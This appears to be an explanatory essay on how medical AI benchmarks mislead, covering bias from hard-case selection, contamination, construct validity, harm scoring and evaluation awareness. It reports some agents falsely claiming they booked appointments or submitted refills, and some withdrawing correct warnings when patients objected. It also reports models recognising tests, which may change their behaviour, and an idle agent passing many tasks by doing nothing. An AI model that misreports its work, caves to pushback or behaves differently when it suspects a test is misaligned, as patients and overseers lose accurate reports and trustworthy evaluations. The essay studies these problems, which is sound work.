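A's average falls by 12.5 points although the model hasn't changed, and B goes from a tie to a clear lead. The bias may later reverse, because if A's developer uses these failures to improve its next model, that model will probably gain more on this benchmark than in ordinary use. This may explain part of OpenAI's later progress on HealthBench Professional.

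Phang, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by testing 18 older language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used one model at a time to remove easy questions from four tests of language understanding, then scored all the models on what remained. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did much worse, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

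Later studies suggest that a varied pool of models avoids much of this bias. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, keeps only questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. When its designers selected questions with six of the models and tested the seventh, left-out models of middling ability scored about as well as the six used for selection. *RankLLM* (2026) used 30 models to examine 35,550 questions and found that a single family of related models accounted for almost all of a question's difficulty in only 246 cases (0.69%). HealthBench Professional is closer to the older experiments, because OpenAI chose the hard cases based on its own models' failures.

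Selecting tasks that models fail also raises the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks have wrong answer keys, and a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. If the designers keep only the tasks the model fails, they keep 98 sound tasks and all 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to 17%. Phang and colleagues likewise found that filtering favoured questions whose answers people disagreed on. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural understanding, therefore included a manual review of its hard questions, including 147 that all four of its screening models had missed.

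Selecting hard cases is still useful, because a company learns much more about how its model fails. If it can afford rubrics for 500 cases, it would get 50 hard ones at a natural rate of 10%, but 175 at the raised rate of 35%. It can also undo the distortion by recording the original shares and weighting the results by them. For Model A, 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 80 gives 75 again.

### When to retire a benchmark

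Hard benchmarks become easy as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 widely used language-model benchmarks and defined saturation as the point where the best models' scores no longer reliably differ. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation by this measure. Keeping the questions private did little to prevent saturation. The difference between age groups was small: 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. That gap could be due to chance, although *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls age a strong predictor of saturation.

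Like MedQA, a saturated benchmark can still expose a weak model, but designers of rankings have less use for it and often drop it.

### The InclusionMed audit

The InclusionMed project collected 388 benchmarks and chose from them for its November 2026 index of medical AI. All but 18 of the 388 dated from 2025 or 2026, and 49 were agentic. Outsiders could re-run 104 of them directly. Another 111 had some of their material available, 80 had restricted or conditional access, and 93 had nothing public.

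The project judged candidate benchmarks on six criteria: relevance to healthcare, sound construction, availability, what each would add to the collection, up-to-date and uncontaminated content, and ability to distinguish between models. An AI agent gathered the evidence and drafted assessments for the researchers to review. Eight benchmarks made the shortlist, and the researchers ran the same eight models on all of them.

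Besides the three saturated knowledge tests, the project dropped HealthBench, because the standard deviation of the eight models' scores was no more than 4 points, even though the models ranged from lightweight to flagship. That left four public benchmarks: HealthBench Professional, PhysicianBench, CHI-Bench and 22 health tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a broader agent benchmark. The project added its own private diagnostic test, bringing the total to 1,034 tasks.

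| Feature | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Set in the United States | 318 of the 338 with a known setting | 94% |
| In English | 964 of 1,034 | 93% |
| Text only | 1,032 of 1,034 | 99.8% |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 728 of 1,034 | 70% |
| Psychiatry, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, or general practice | 207 of 1,034 | 20% |
| Follow-up and monitoring | 7 of 1,034 | 0.7% |

The 94% covers only the third of tasks with an identifiable country. The private test makes up 30% of the tasks, so the table partly reflects the project's own choices. Still, few of the tasks resemble the work of a clinic outside the United States, or of one that mostly monitors patients after treatment.

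On follow-up cases in HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.2 and Kimi K3 scored 29.0, but there are at most six such cases. Each benchmark counts for a fifth of the index however many tasks it has, so one task from Agents' Last Exam affects the index as much as about 24 HealthBench Professional cases.

None of the four public benchmarks is mainly about helping patients. HealthBench, which includes questions from the public, might have helped fill that gap. It was removed because models scored similarly on it, which is a reasonable rule for a ranking. But similar scores can mean either that the grading is too noisy to separate the models or that they all give the public equally good advice, which would be worth knowing.

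### Acting and holding back

Benchmarks can also reward action too often. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a "compliance bias" in tests of agents. An agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to finish the task scores well, while an agent that stops to ask may get nothing. The choice of tasks can strengthen this bias. APEX-Accounting's designers removed 24 tasks in which the model should refuse or ask for clarification, partly because a person would have had to respond. HealthCraft's original tasks also favour action, which is why Dent added the ten restraint tasks.

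In many MedAgentBench tasks, the agent must check a result and place an order only if necessary. In some of these tasks most patients need no order, so an agent can often pass by doing nothing. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, tested an agent that ended every run immediately without opening a record. It passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the benchmark's two versions. When they trained a small model on the second version, it learned within 200 steps to do nothing, and failed every task that required action.

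Mantravadi and colleagues then limited the number of no-action tasks and corrected other faults, leaving 508 tasks. They report the two kinds of decision separately.

| Agent | All 508 tasks (%) | Action needed, 463 tasks | No action needed, 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1 | 76.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Agent that does nothing | 8.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

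GPT-5.5 leads GPT-4o by only 4.5 points overall, but by 24 points on tasks where no action is needed. This larger gap has little effect on the overall score because most tasks in the revised benchmark now require action. An agent that placed an unnecessary order in all 45 no-action tasks would lose only 8.9 points overall.

Pairing tasks can show whether an agent distinguishes when to act from when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of non-medical tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. A clinical pair might describe two patients with the same low potassium result, only one of whom has kidney failure. The agent should order potassium for the patient with healthy kidneys and consult a physician about the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent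 that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p would pass p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks poorly predicted whether a model would hold back when it should. Some agents recognized the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it before checking whether another seat was available. More reasoning may not help much. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini correctly left code unchanged in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect.

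But holding back can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of NOHARM's cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' advice. In every NOHARM case, a doctor had already asked a specialist for help, so inaction was probably more dangerous than it would be in routine care. To test an agent that screens routine blood results, a hospital would need many more cases in which the right decision is to order nothing.

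## Does a high score show the skill the benchmark is named after?

An exam question might describe a man who has had a fever and headaches for three days, came home from Ghana two weeks ago, and has parasites on his blood film. A model that answers "malaria" gets the mark. In a clinic, the same man might say only that he feels feverish, and the doctor would have to ask about travel and order the blood film before the diagnosis became easy. Designers could call either task a test of diagnosis, but only the second tests whether a model can work out what to ask and which tests to order.

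*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The exam question may be a valid test of recognizing malaria from a full description, but it is a poor test of finding malaria in a patient. Better graders and more questions would make the score more precise but would not fix this.

### AgentClinic: from exam question to consultation

Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, turned 215 exam cases from MedQA into simulated consultations. GPT-4 sorted the facts of each case into a structured file, which the researchers checked by hand. Four language models then each receive a different part of the file. The malaria case would look like this:

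| Agent | What it knows at the start | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (the model under test) | Its task | Asks questions, requests tests and names a diagnosis |
| Patient | The fever, the headaches and the trip to Ghana | Answers the doctor |
| Measurement | The temperature and the blood film | Reports results on request |
| Moderator | The answer, "malaria" | Compares the doctor's diagnosis with it |

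The doctor agent has 20 exchanges with the patient and measurement agents before it must give a diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues also built consultations from real hospital records.

| Doctor model | Exam cases (%) | Hospital records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 |
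| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Language models had reached 90.2% on the ordinary exam questions by November 2023. In the worst case, a model's accuracy in consultations was less than a tenth of its exam accuracy. Exam scores only weakly predicted consultation scores, though the seven models tested are too few to measure the link precisely.

Some of the fall comes from the answer format rather than from having to ask questions. MedQA lists possible answers, whereas the doctor agent has to name the disease without a list. The simulation's settings also affect accuracy. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the exchanges from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. When Mixtral played the patient instead of GPT-4, accuracy fell from 52% to 46%. In a version with seven languages, GPT-4 scored 40% in English and 11% in Chinese.

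The simulated patients are only moderately realistic. Three clinicians gave them an average of 6.7 out of 10 and said they talked too much. Schmidgall and colleagues also told some patient agents to distrust the doctor because of a prejudice, but GPT-4 sometimes refused to play the role. So although AgentClinic is closer to a consultation than an exam is, it mostly tests how well a model questions another, fairly cooperative model.

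### The same case, written out or found by questioning

AgentClinic's published results cover models from 2024 or earlier. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison with newer models, giving them 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) in two forms. In the interactive form, the model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient, who answers only what the model asks, or to request tests and receive the real results from the report. In the written form, the model gets everything the patient knows and every test result at once. Neither form has answer options, so the difference in scores comes from having to gather the information.

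The table counts a diagnosis as successful if it was right or partly right. A partly right diagnosis named the right kind of disease without the detail.

| Model | Written case (%) | Own questioning (%) | GLM 5.3 Flash's questioning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
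| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model scored 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points lower when it had to ask the questions itself. GPT-6 Luna ranked first on written cases but third on questioning. A clinic choosing a model to take patients' histories could easily pick the wrong one from the first column.

For the last column, Ravenda and colleagues gave each model the record of GLM 5.3 Flash's consultations, without its diagnoses, and asked for a conclusion. Llama 4 Scout's success rate doubled. The weaker models could interpret the findings much better than they could obtain them. Asking more questions wasn't enough. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their scores still differed by more than 20 points.

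The gap between the first two columns probably overstates how badly the models ask questions. The written case includes every test result, and some, such as a biopsy, may be enough to make the diagnosis. Doctors would also do worse without the full case, but the study tested only models. Most were small or inexpensive versions, so the largest models might show a smaller gap.

Other simulations show a similar pattern. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that success fell by about 20% on average when models had to gather the evidence themselves, and that GPT-5 also dropped substantially. GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 on complete cases but trailed both in the interactive version. *ClinVerse* (2026) also reports that model rankings changed considerably between complete and interactive cases, and that GPT models generally gained more than others from having all the information.

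A model also has to keep a correct diagnosis as new findings arrive. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tracked diagnoses over several rounds of a case. Gemini 3 Pro lost the right diagnosis in 8 of the 13 cases where it had found it. Claude Opus 4.6 lost it in 3 of 12 and corrected 7 of its 8 wrong diagnoses. These rates are rough, with only about 20 cases per model. A test that scores only the final answer can't detect such reversals.

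### Right answers without the image

A model can also get the right answer without using the evidence a question is meant to test. Researchers at Microsoft tested six models for this by altering multiple-choice questions that come with medical images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The figures below come from the preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), and may differ from the published ones.

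The questions came from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Clinicians picked 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Change to the questions | Number of questions | GPT-5 before (%) | GPT-5 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
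| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7 | 32.0 |
| All wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7 | 20.0 |
| All wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3 | 90.9 |
| Image swapped so that another option is right | 40 | 83.3 | 51.7 |

With the images removed, GPT-5 still got 37.7% of the image-dependent questions right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. Gu and colleagues infer that the models relied on other cues, such as how common a disease is, or had memorized the questions in training. GPT-4o usually declined to answer and scored 3.4%. The prompt told models to reply only with an option, so guessing followed the instructions. But the scoring rewarded guessing over saying that the image was missing, even though saying so is safer in a clinic.

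The researchers replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5 then fell to the level of random guessing, so its earlier success had depended on the original options. It may have remembered them, or the wrong answers may have given a hint, since question writers choose them to resemble the right one. With the image, the same change made the questions easier because the unrelated options were simple to rule out.

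Reordering the options alone gave weaker evidence. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, or ten questions, and o4-mini's didn't change. With the image, reordering raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points, which Gu and colleagues say may be random variation. The drop without the image may also be random.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell by almost 32 points. The researchers take this as a sign that models had learned to pair certain images with certain answers. But GPT-5 still got about half of the altered questions right, so it often responded to the new image. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

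Some of the models' explanations described features of an image that the model had never received, and others gave faulty reasons for a correct answer. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' accuracy on the two tests where the researchers tried it.

Clinicians who rated what each benchmark demands judged that NEJM questions require both careful reasoning and close reading of images, while most JAMA questions can be answered from the text. A radiology department would therefore learn very little from a good JAMA score. Gu and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate readiness for medical use, and that developers should also publish results on altered questions. They also found that newer models did modestly better even on the altered questions.

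### Are these results out of date?

The six models were old by the time the journal published the study. GPT-5, the newest GPT model among them, came out in August 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models that hospitals can buy now. But a higher score from a newer model wouldn't show that it reads images better, because better guessing also raises scores. Someone would have to repeat the study's alterations with the newer model to find out.

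*Medmarks* tested the effect of reordering the answer options, using some slightly newer models. On a small test of medical reasoning, GPT-5.1's scores varied by 5 points when the order changed and by 3 when it stayed the same. The figures were 5 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 11 and 2 for Grok 4. So by late 2025, sensitivity to option order was small in some leading models but large in at least one.

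Newer models also do worse on unfamiliar questions. The data vendor Mercor wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA-MM, a public test with medical images.

| Model | Public questions (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 | 62.1 |

The new questions may be harder, which would lower every model's score. That wouldn't easily explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 21 points and GPT-5.4 lost only 12, although with 200 questions some of the difference could be chance. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer enough.

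### Contamination and LiveMedBench

One possible reason for such a gap is *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers. A contaminated score partly measures memory. Developers rarely disclose their training data in full, so outsiders usually must infer contamination from the scores. They can compare a model's scores on public and new questions, as Mercor did, or on cases from before and after its training data ends.

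*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses dates to guard against contamination, since only cases newer than a model's training data are safe from it. Each week, software collects new discussions from four online medical communities in English and Chinese, where verified doctors answer questions. AI models turn each discussion into a case, check the doctor's advice against medical literature, and write a rubric from it. The benchmark had 2,756 cases when the paper came out, the oldest from 2023.

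Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on those newer cases than on the whole collection. Kimi-K2's score dropped the most, by about 4 points. The difference between old and new cases is probably larger, because the whole collection includes the new ones.

Yan and colleagues think this confirms widespread contamination, but it could also be explained by the models lacking recent medical knowledge or by the newer cases being harder. To examine whether the models lacked knowledge, the researchers let six of them look up medical literature while answering cases from January 2026.

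| Model | All cases (%) | January 2026 (%) | January 2026, with literature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Giving the models the literature recovered most of the loss for four of the six and more than half for a fifth, GPT-OSS 120B. This suggests that missing knowledge caused much of the fall. But Yan and colleagues didn't provide literature for the older cases, where it might have raised scores as well. A better test would use the same cases to compare models trained before the cases appeared with models trained afterward.

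Each rubric comes from what particular doctors wrote online, so a model can lose points for sound advice that those doctors didn't mention. The low scores therefore don't measure how often the models give bad advice. The comparison between old and new cases is more informative than the 39.2%.

Contamination may also have affected the comparison of written cases and questioning. Ravenda and colleagues' case reports go back to 1992, and a model that had read one during training would recognize it more easily from the full text than from a single sentence. Some of the 25 to 37 point drop could therefore come from weaker recall rather than poor questioning. New cases wouldn't remove every advantage, since a model can also train on similar tasks without seeing the test.

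### Can models tell a test from real use?

Safety tests also rely on the assumption that a model behaves in the test as it would with real users, which is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which.

They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

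These figures may not apply to a hospital. The test records were mostly short questions, while the real ones included many coding sessions, so a model could have sorted them partly by the type of work. The ratings also depended on which model had produced a real conversation. Most importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show that models can recognize many tests, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently when they do.

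Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

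A model that recognizes a test might be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because it believes no real patient is involved, so its score could be too high or too low. Suppose an agent places a dangerous order in 1% of runs it believes are tests and 3% of runs it believes are real. If it recognizes 90% of a benchmark's runs as tests, the benchmark will show a rate of 1.2% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3%). In a hospital, where it believes the work is real, the rate will be 3%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 3%.

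A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is less of a problem for a high capability score than for a safety score. A model that finds malaria by asking the right questions has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knows the patient is simulated. A safety score has to predict what the model will usually do, so Li and colleagues recommend that developers report both the results and how easily models recognize the test.

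## Can a benchmark show that serious errors are rare?

Even if a model behaves in a test exactly as it would with real patients, its average score can hide the most harmful errors. For example, one model might score 80 out of 100 on every one of 100 cases, while another scores 84 on 95 of those cases and 4 on the remaining five, where it gives dangerous advice. Both average 80, so a leaderboard would show a tie.

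### Ways of scoring harm

Designers can make dangerous answers stand out in several ways. In an invented example, two models each answer the earlier warfarin question four times. Model A scores 0.80 every time. Model B writes three perfect answers, then one that scores 0.20 and tells the daughter to stop her father's warfarin.

| Way of scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
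| Average, with 0.50 deducted for a serious error | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Average, with zero for any answer containing a serious error | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Worst of the four answers | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Answers rated as seriously harmful | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

If a benchmark subtracts points for a dangerous sentence, enough good work elsewhere in the answer can offset the loss. Giving the whole answer a zero, as HealthCraft does for safety-critical failures, prevents this within a single answer but has little effect on an average. It lowers Model B's average by only 0.05 because the bad answer had scored just 0.20. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, setting that answer to zero lowers the average by at most 0.001.

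Scoring a model by the worst of several answers is more sensitive, but the score depends on the number of attempts. A model that makes a serious error in 1% of its answers will make at least one in about 4% of sets of four answers and 15% of sets of 16. Models can be compared this way only if they get the same number of attempts.

The last row counts serious errors separately instead of blending them into a score. It is the only one of the five that directly estimates how often a model makes such errors, although someone first has to decide which errors are serious.

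### What an error-free test can show

Suppose a model makes no serious errors in 525 independent cases, the number in HealthBench Professional. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error might not have come up. If each case has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

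(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 525 | 0.57% | 57 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without one, six times as many cases as the original HealthBench contains. A single serious error would raise the requirement to about 47,000. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of that limit, would have a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 30,000 cases.

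Variants of the same case don't count as independent. The 1,100 items in NOHARM, the safety benchmark based on electronic consultations, are 11 versions each of 100 cases. Wu and colleagues found that results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation. This makes the 1,100 items equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent cases. A model that made no severe errors on the benchmark could therefore still have a severe-error rate as high as 1.6% to 2.6%, rather than the 0.27% obtained from 3/1,100.

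The bound also holds only for cases like those tested. If an agent handles 30,000 potassium orders without a serious error, and 300 of them are for patients with kidney failure, the bound is 0.01% for all the orders but 1% for those 300. A kidney ward would need the second figure. If the test had included no patients with kidney failure, it would give the ward no bound.

Designers can also reduce the number of tests needed by concentrating on dangerous cases. If serious potassium errors happened only in patients with kidney failure, and 1% of orders were for such patients, 300 error-free tests on them would limit the error rate in that group to about 1%, and the overall rate to about 1 in 10,000. This takes a hundredth as many tests as sampling from all orders, but it works only if the designers have identified every kind of dangerous case and know how common each is.

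Grading errors make rare failures harder to measure. If a judge catches only 80% of serious errors, the test needs 37,500 cases instead of 30,000. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, even a perfect model would produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000 cases, and physicians would have to review them all. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a system in which a panel of models scores harm, cites a study by Nasser that found almost no agreement between model judges on absolute scores. The panel scored 2,849 valid responses to 3,000 questions. The other 151 questions are about 5% of the total, so finding no serious errors in the scored responses couldn't by itself show that the error rate across all 3,000 was below 5%.

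Small tests are also weak evidence that two models are equally safe. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* found no significant difference in harmful content between six systems (P = 0.55), but physicians judged answers to only 100 of NYU Langone's clinical queries. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3% would require about 770 separate queries per system.

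### Severe errors in NOHARM

NOHARM grades each action that a model recommends or leaves out. Three physicians rate the action from 1 to 9 by weighing its benefits against its harms. Leaving out an action rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission.

| Rating of the action | Severity of the error | Weight in the main score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | Severe | 24 |
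| 2 or 8 | Moderate | 8 |
| 3 or 7 | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | No error; benefit uncertain | 1/3 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise, it drops to moderate. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they produced a stable ranking of models, so the weight of 24 is not an estimate of how much worse a severe error is for a patient. The weights don't affect the share of cases with a severe error, which the researchers report separately.

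One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

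The NOHARM evaluation covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, whereas general models did better than specialist products on the NYU Langone queries. This difference may be partly because NOHARM rewards complete advice. General models improved when the prompt asked for completeness, but the clinical tools did worse with that prompt, perhaps because their makers had already given them suitable instructions.

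Most of the severe errors were omissions, which a test that checked only for harmful statements would miss. A busy physician could easily miss them too, because an incomplete plan can look complete.

Wu and colleagues point out that these percentages are not rates of harm to patients. The automated grader often counts an action as missing if the model only implies it, and many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange anyway. Both raise the rates. But the rule that all three physicians must agree lowers them, and the researchers added missing details to some cases, which may have made those cases easier. Even the lowest rate, 2.9%, is far too high to call severe errors rare if a clinic treated the advice as complete and followed it without checking.

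### Conversations with simulated patients

For PatientAgentBench, released in July 2026, Vatanparvar and colleagues tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios each, which produced 12,000 conversations. Every model had the same 15 tools. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of conversations that scored at least 3 out of 5, the pass mark.

| Model | Overall score (1–5) | Clinical safety (%) | Workflow accuracy (%) | Triage (%) |
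|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.25 | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 99 | 98 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.78 | 91 | 89 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 94 | 95 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.45 | 80 | 73 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.10 | 56 | 58 | 32 |

The top two models have nearly the same overall score, but GPT-5.5 failed on triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8.

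The weakest agents sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't. Qwen3-Next-80B often reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill without calling any tool. A patient who believed this could go without a medicine for days. The strongest models almost never did this, though they sometimes gave details that didn't match the tool's result. Some Claude models, for example, told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3.

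The most common safety failure was leaving out a crisis line when a patient mentioned suicide. This accounted for most of the lowest safety scores among the weakest agents and nearly all of them among the strongest agents, which had few. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore recommend building crisis information into the software instead of relying on the model to provide it.

All the agents reliably triaged obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine. For example, a patient who wants to change pharmacies may also have worsening symptoms and a record of suicidal thoughts, but agents often made the change without asking any clinical questions. Patients who were sceptical, stoic or terse got the worst triage, and some of the weakest agents withdrew a correct warning when the patient objected.

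Stronger models greatly reduced most of these failures, but a safety pass rate of 98% or 99% doesn't show that serious errors are rare in high-risk conversations. The rate covers all conversations, including routine ones with little opportunity for harm, which score 4 by default. If 60 of the 1,200 conversations involved a suicidal patient, an agent could leave out the crisis line in 12 of those 60, or one in five, and still pass 99% overall.

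The final score is the average of two judges' scores, which can also hide a serious error. A critical violation should get a 1, but if one judge gives a 1 and the other misses the violation and gives a 5, the average is 3 and the conversation passes. Reviewers would be more likely to find rare errors if they examined every conversation that either judge failed.

Better instructions also improved scores. Vatanparvar and colleagues used the judges' explanations to design an agent with built-in rules for clinical screening and safety. With the same model, the overall score rose by 0.21 and pass rates reached nearly 99% on all six qualities. Because they based the design on the benchmark's own findings, the gains might be smaller with patients unlike the simulated ones.

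### Emergency triage by consumer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, in January 2026. The following month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a study that Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes as the chatbot's first independent safety evaluation. They wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians used medical societies' guidelines to set the correct urgency of each. According to TechBriefly (2026), the researchers tested each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance, for a total of 960 interactions.

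The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a trip to the emergency department, in cases such as diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and impending respiratory failure. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke. It also did well on moderately urgent cases, according to NDTV (2026), but showed crisis alerts inconsistently when patients described suicidal thoughts.

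The study tested a realistic use of ChatGPT Health, even if OpenAI didn't intend it, because someone with chest pain may well ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital. OpenAI's disclaimer that the product isn't for diagnosis or treatment is therefore a weak defence in practice. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that there is a real need for such tools because access to healthcare is limited.

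The design is open to stronger objections. The 960 interactions come from only 60 scenarios. If a quarter of those were emergencies, the 52% would depend on 15 distinct cases. If every version of a case also gave the same result, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 74%. The researchers also wrote the scenarios, so the mix of obvious and subtle emergencies may differ from what real users describe. A chatbot could avoid every such failure by sending everyone to the emergency department, so a fair assessment also has to count unnecessary referrals.

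Other tests have produced very different figures. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier UK study, with a different design, in which general chatbots triaged users incorrectly most of the time. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of real patients' questions. These rates aren't comparable because the Mount Sinai figure covers only emergencies, while most patients' questions are probably less dangerous.

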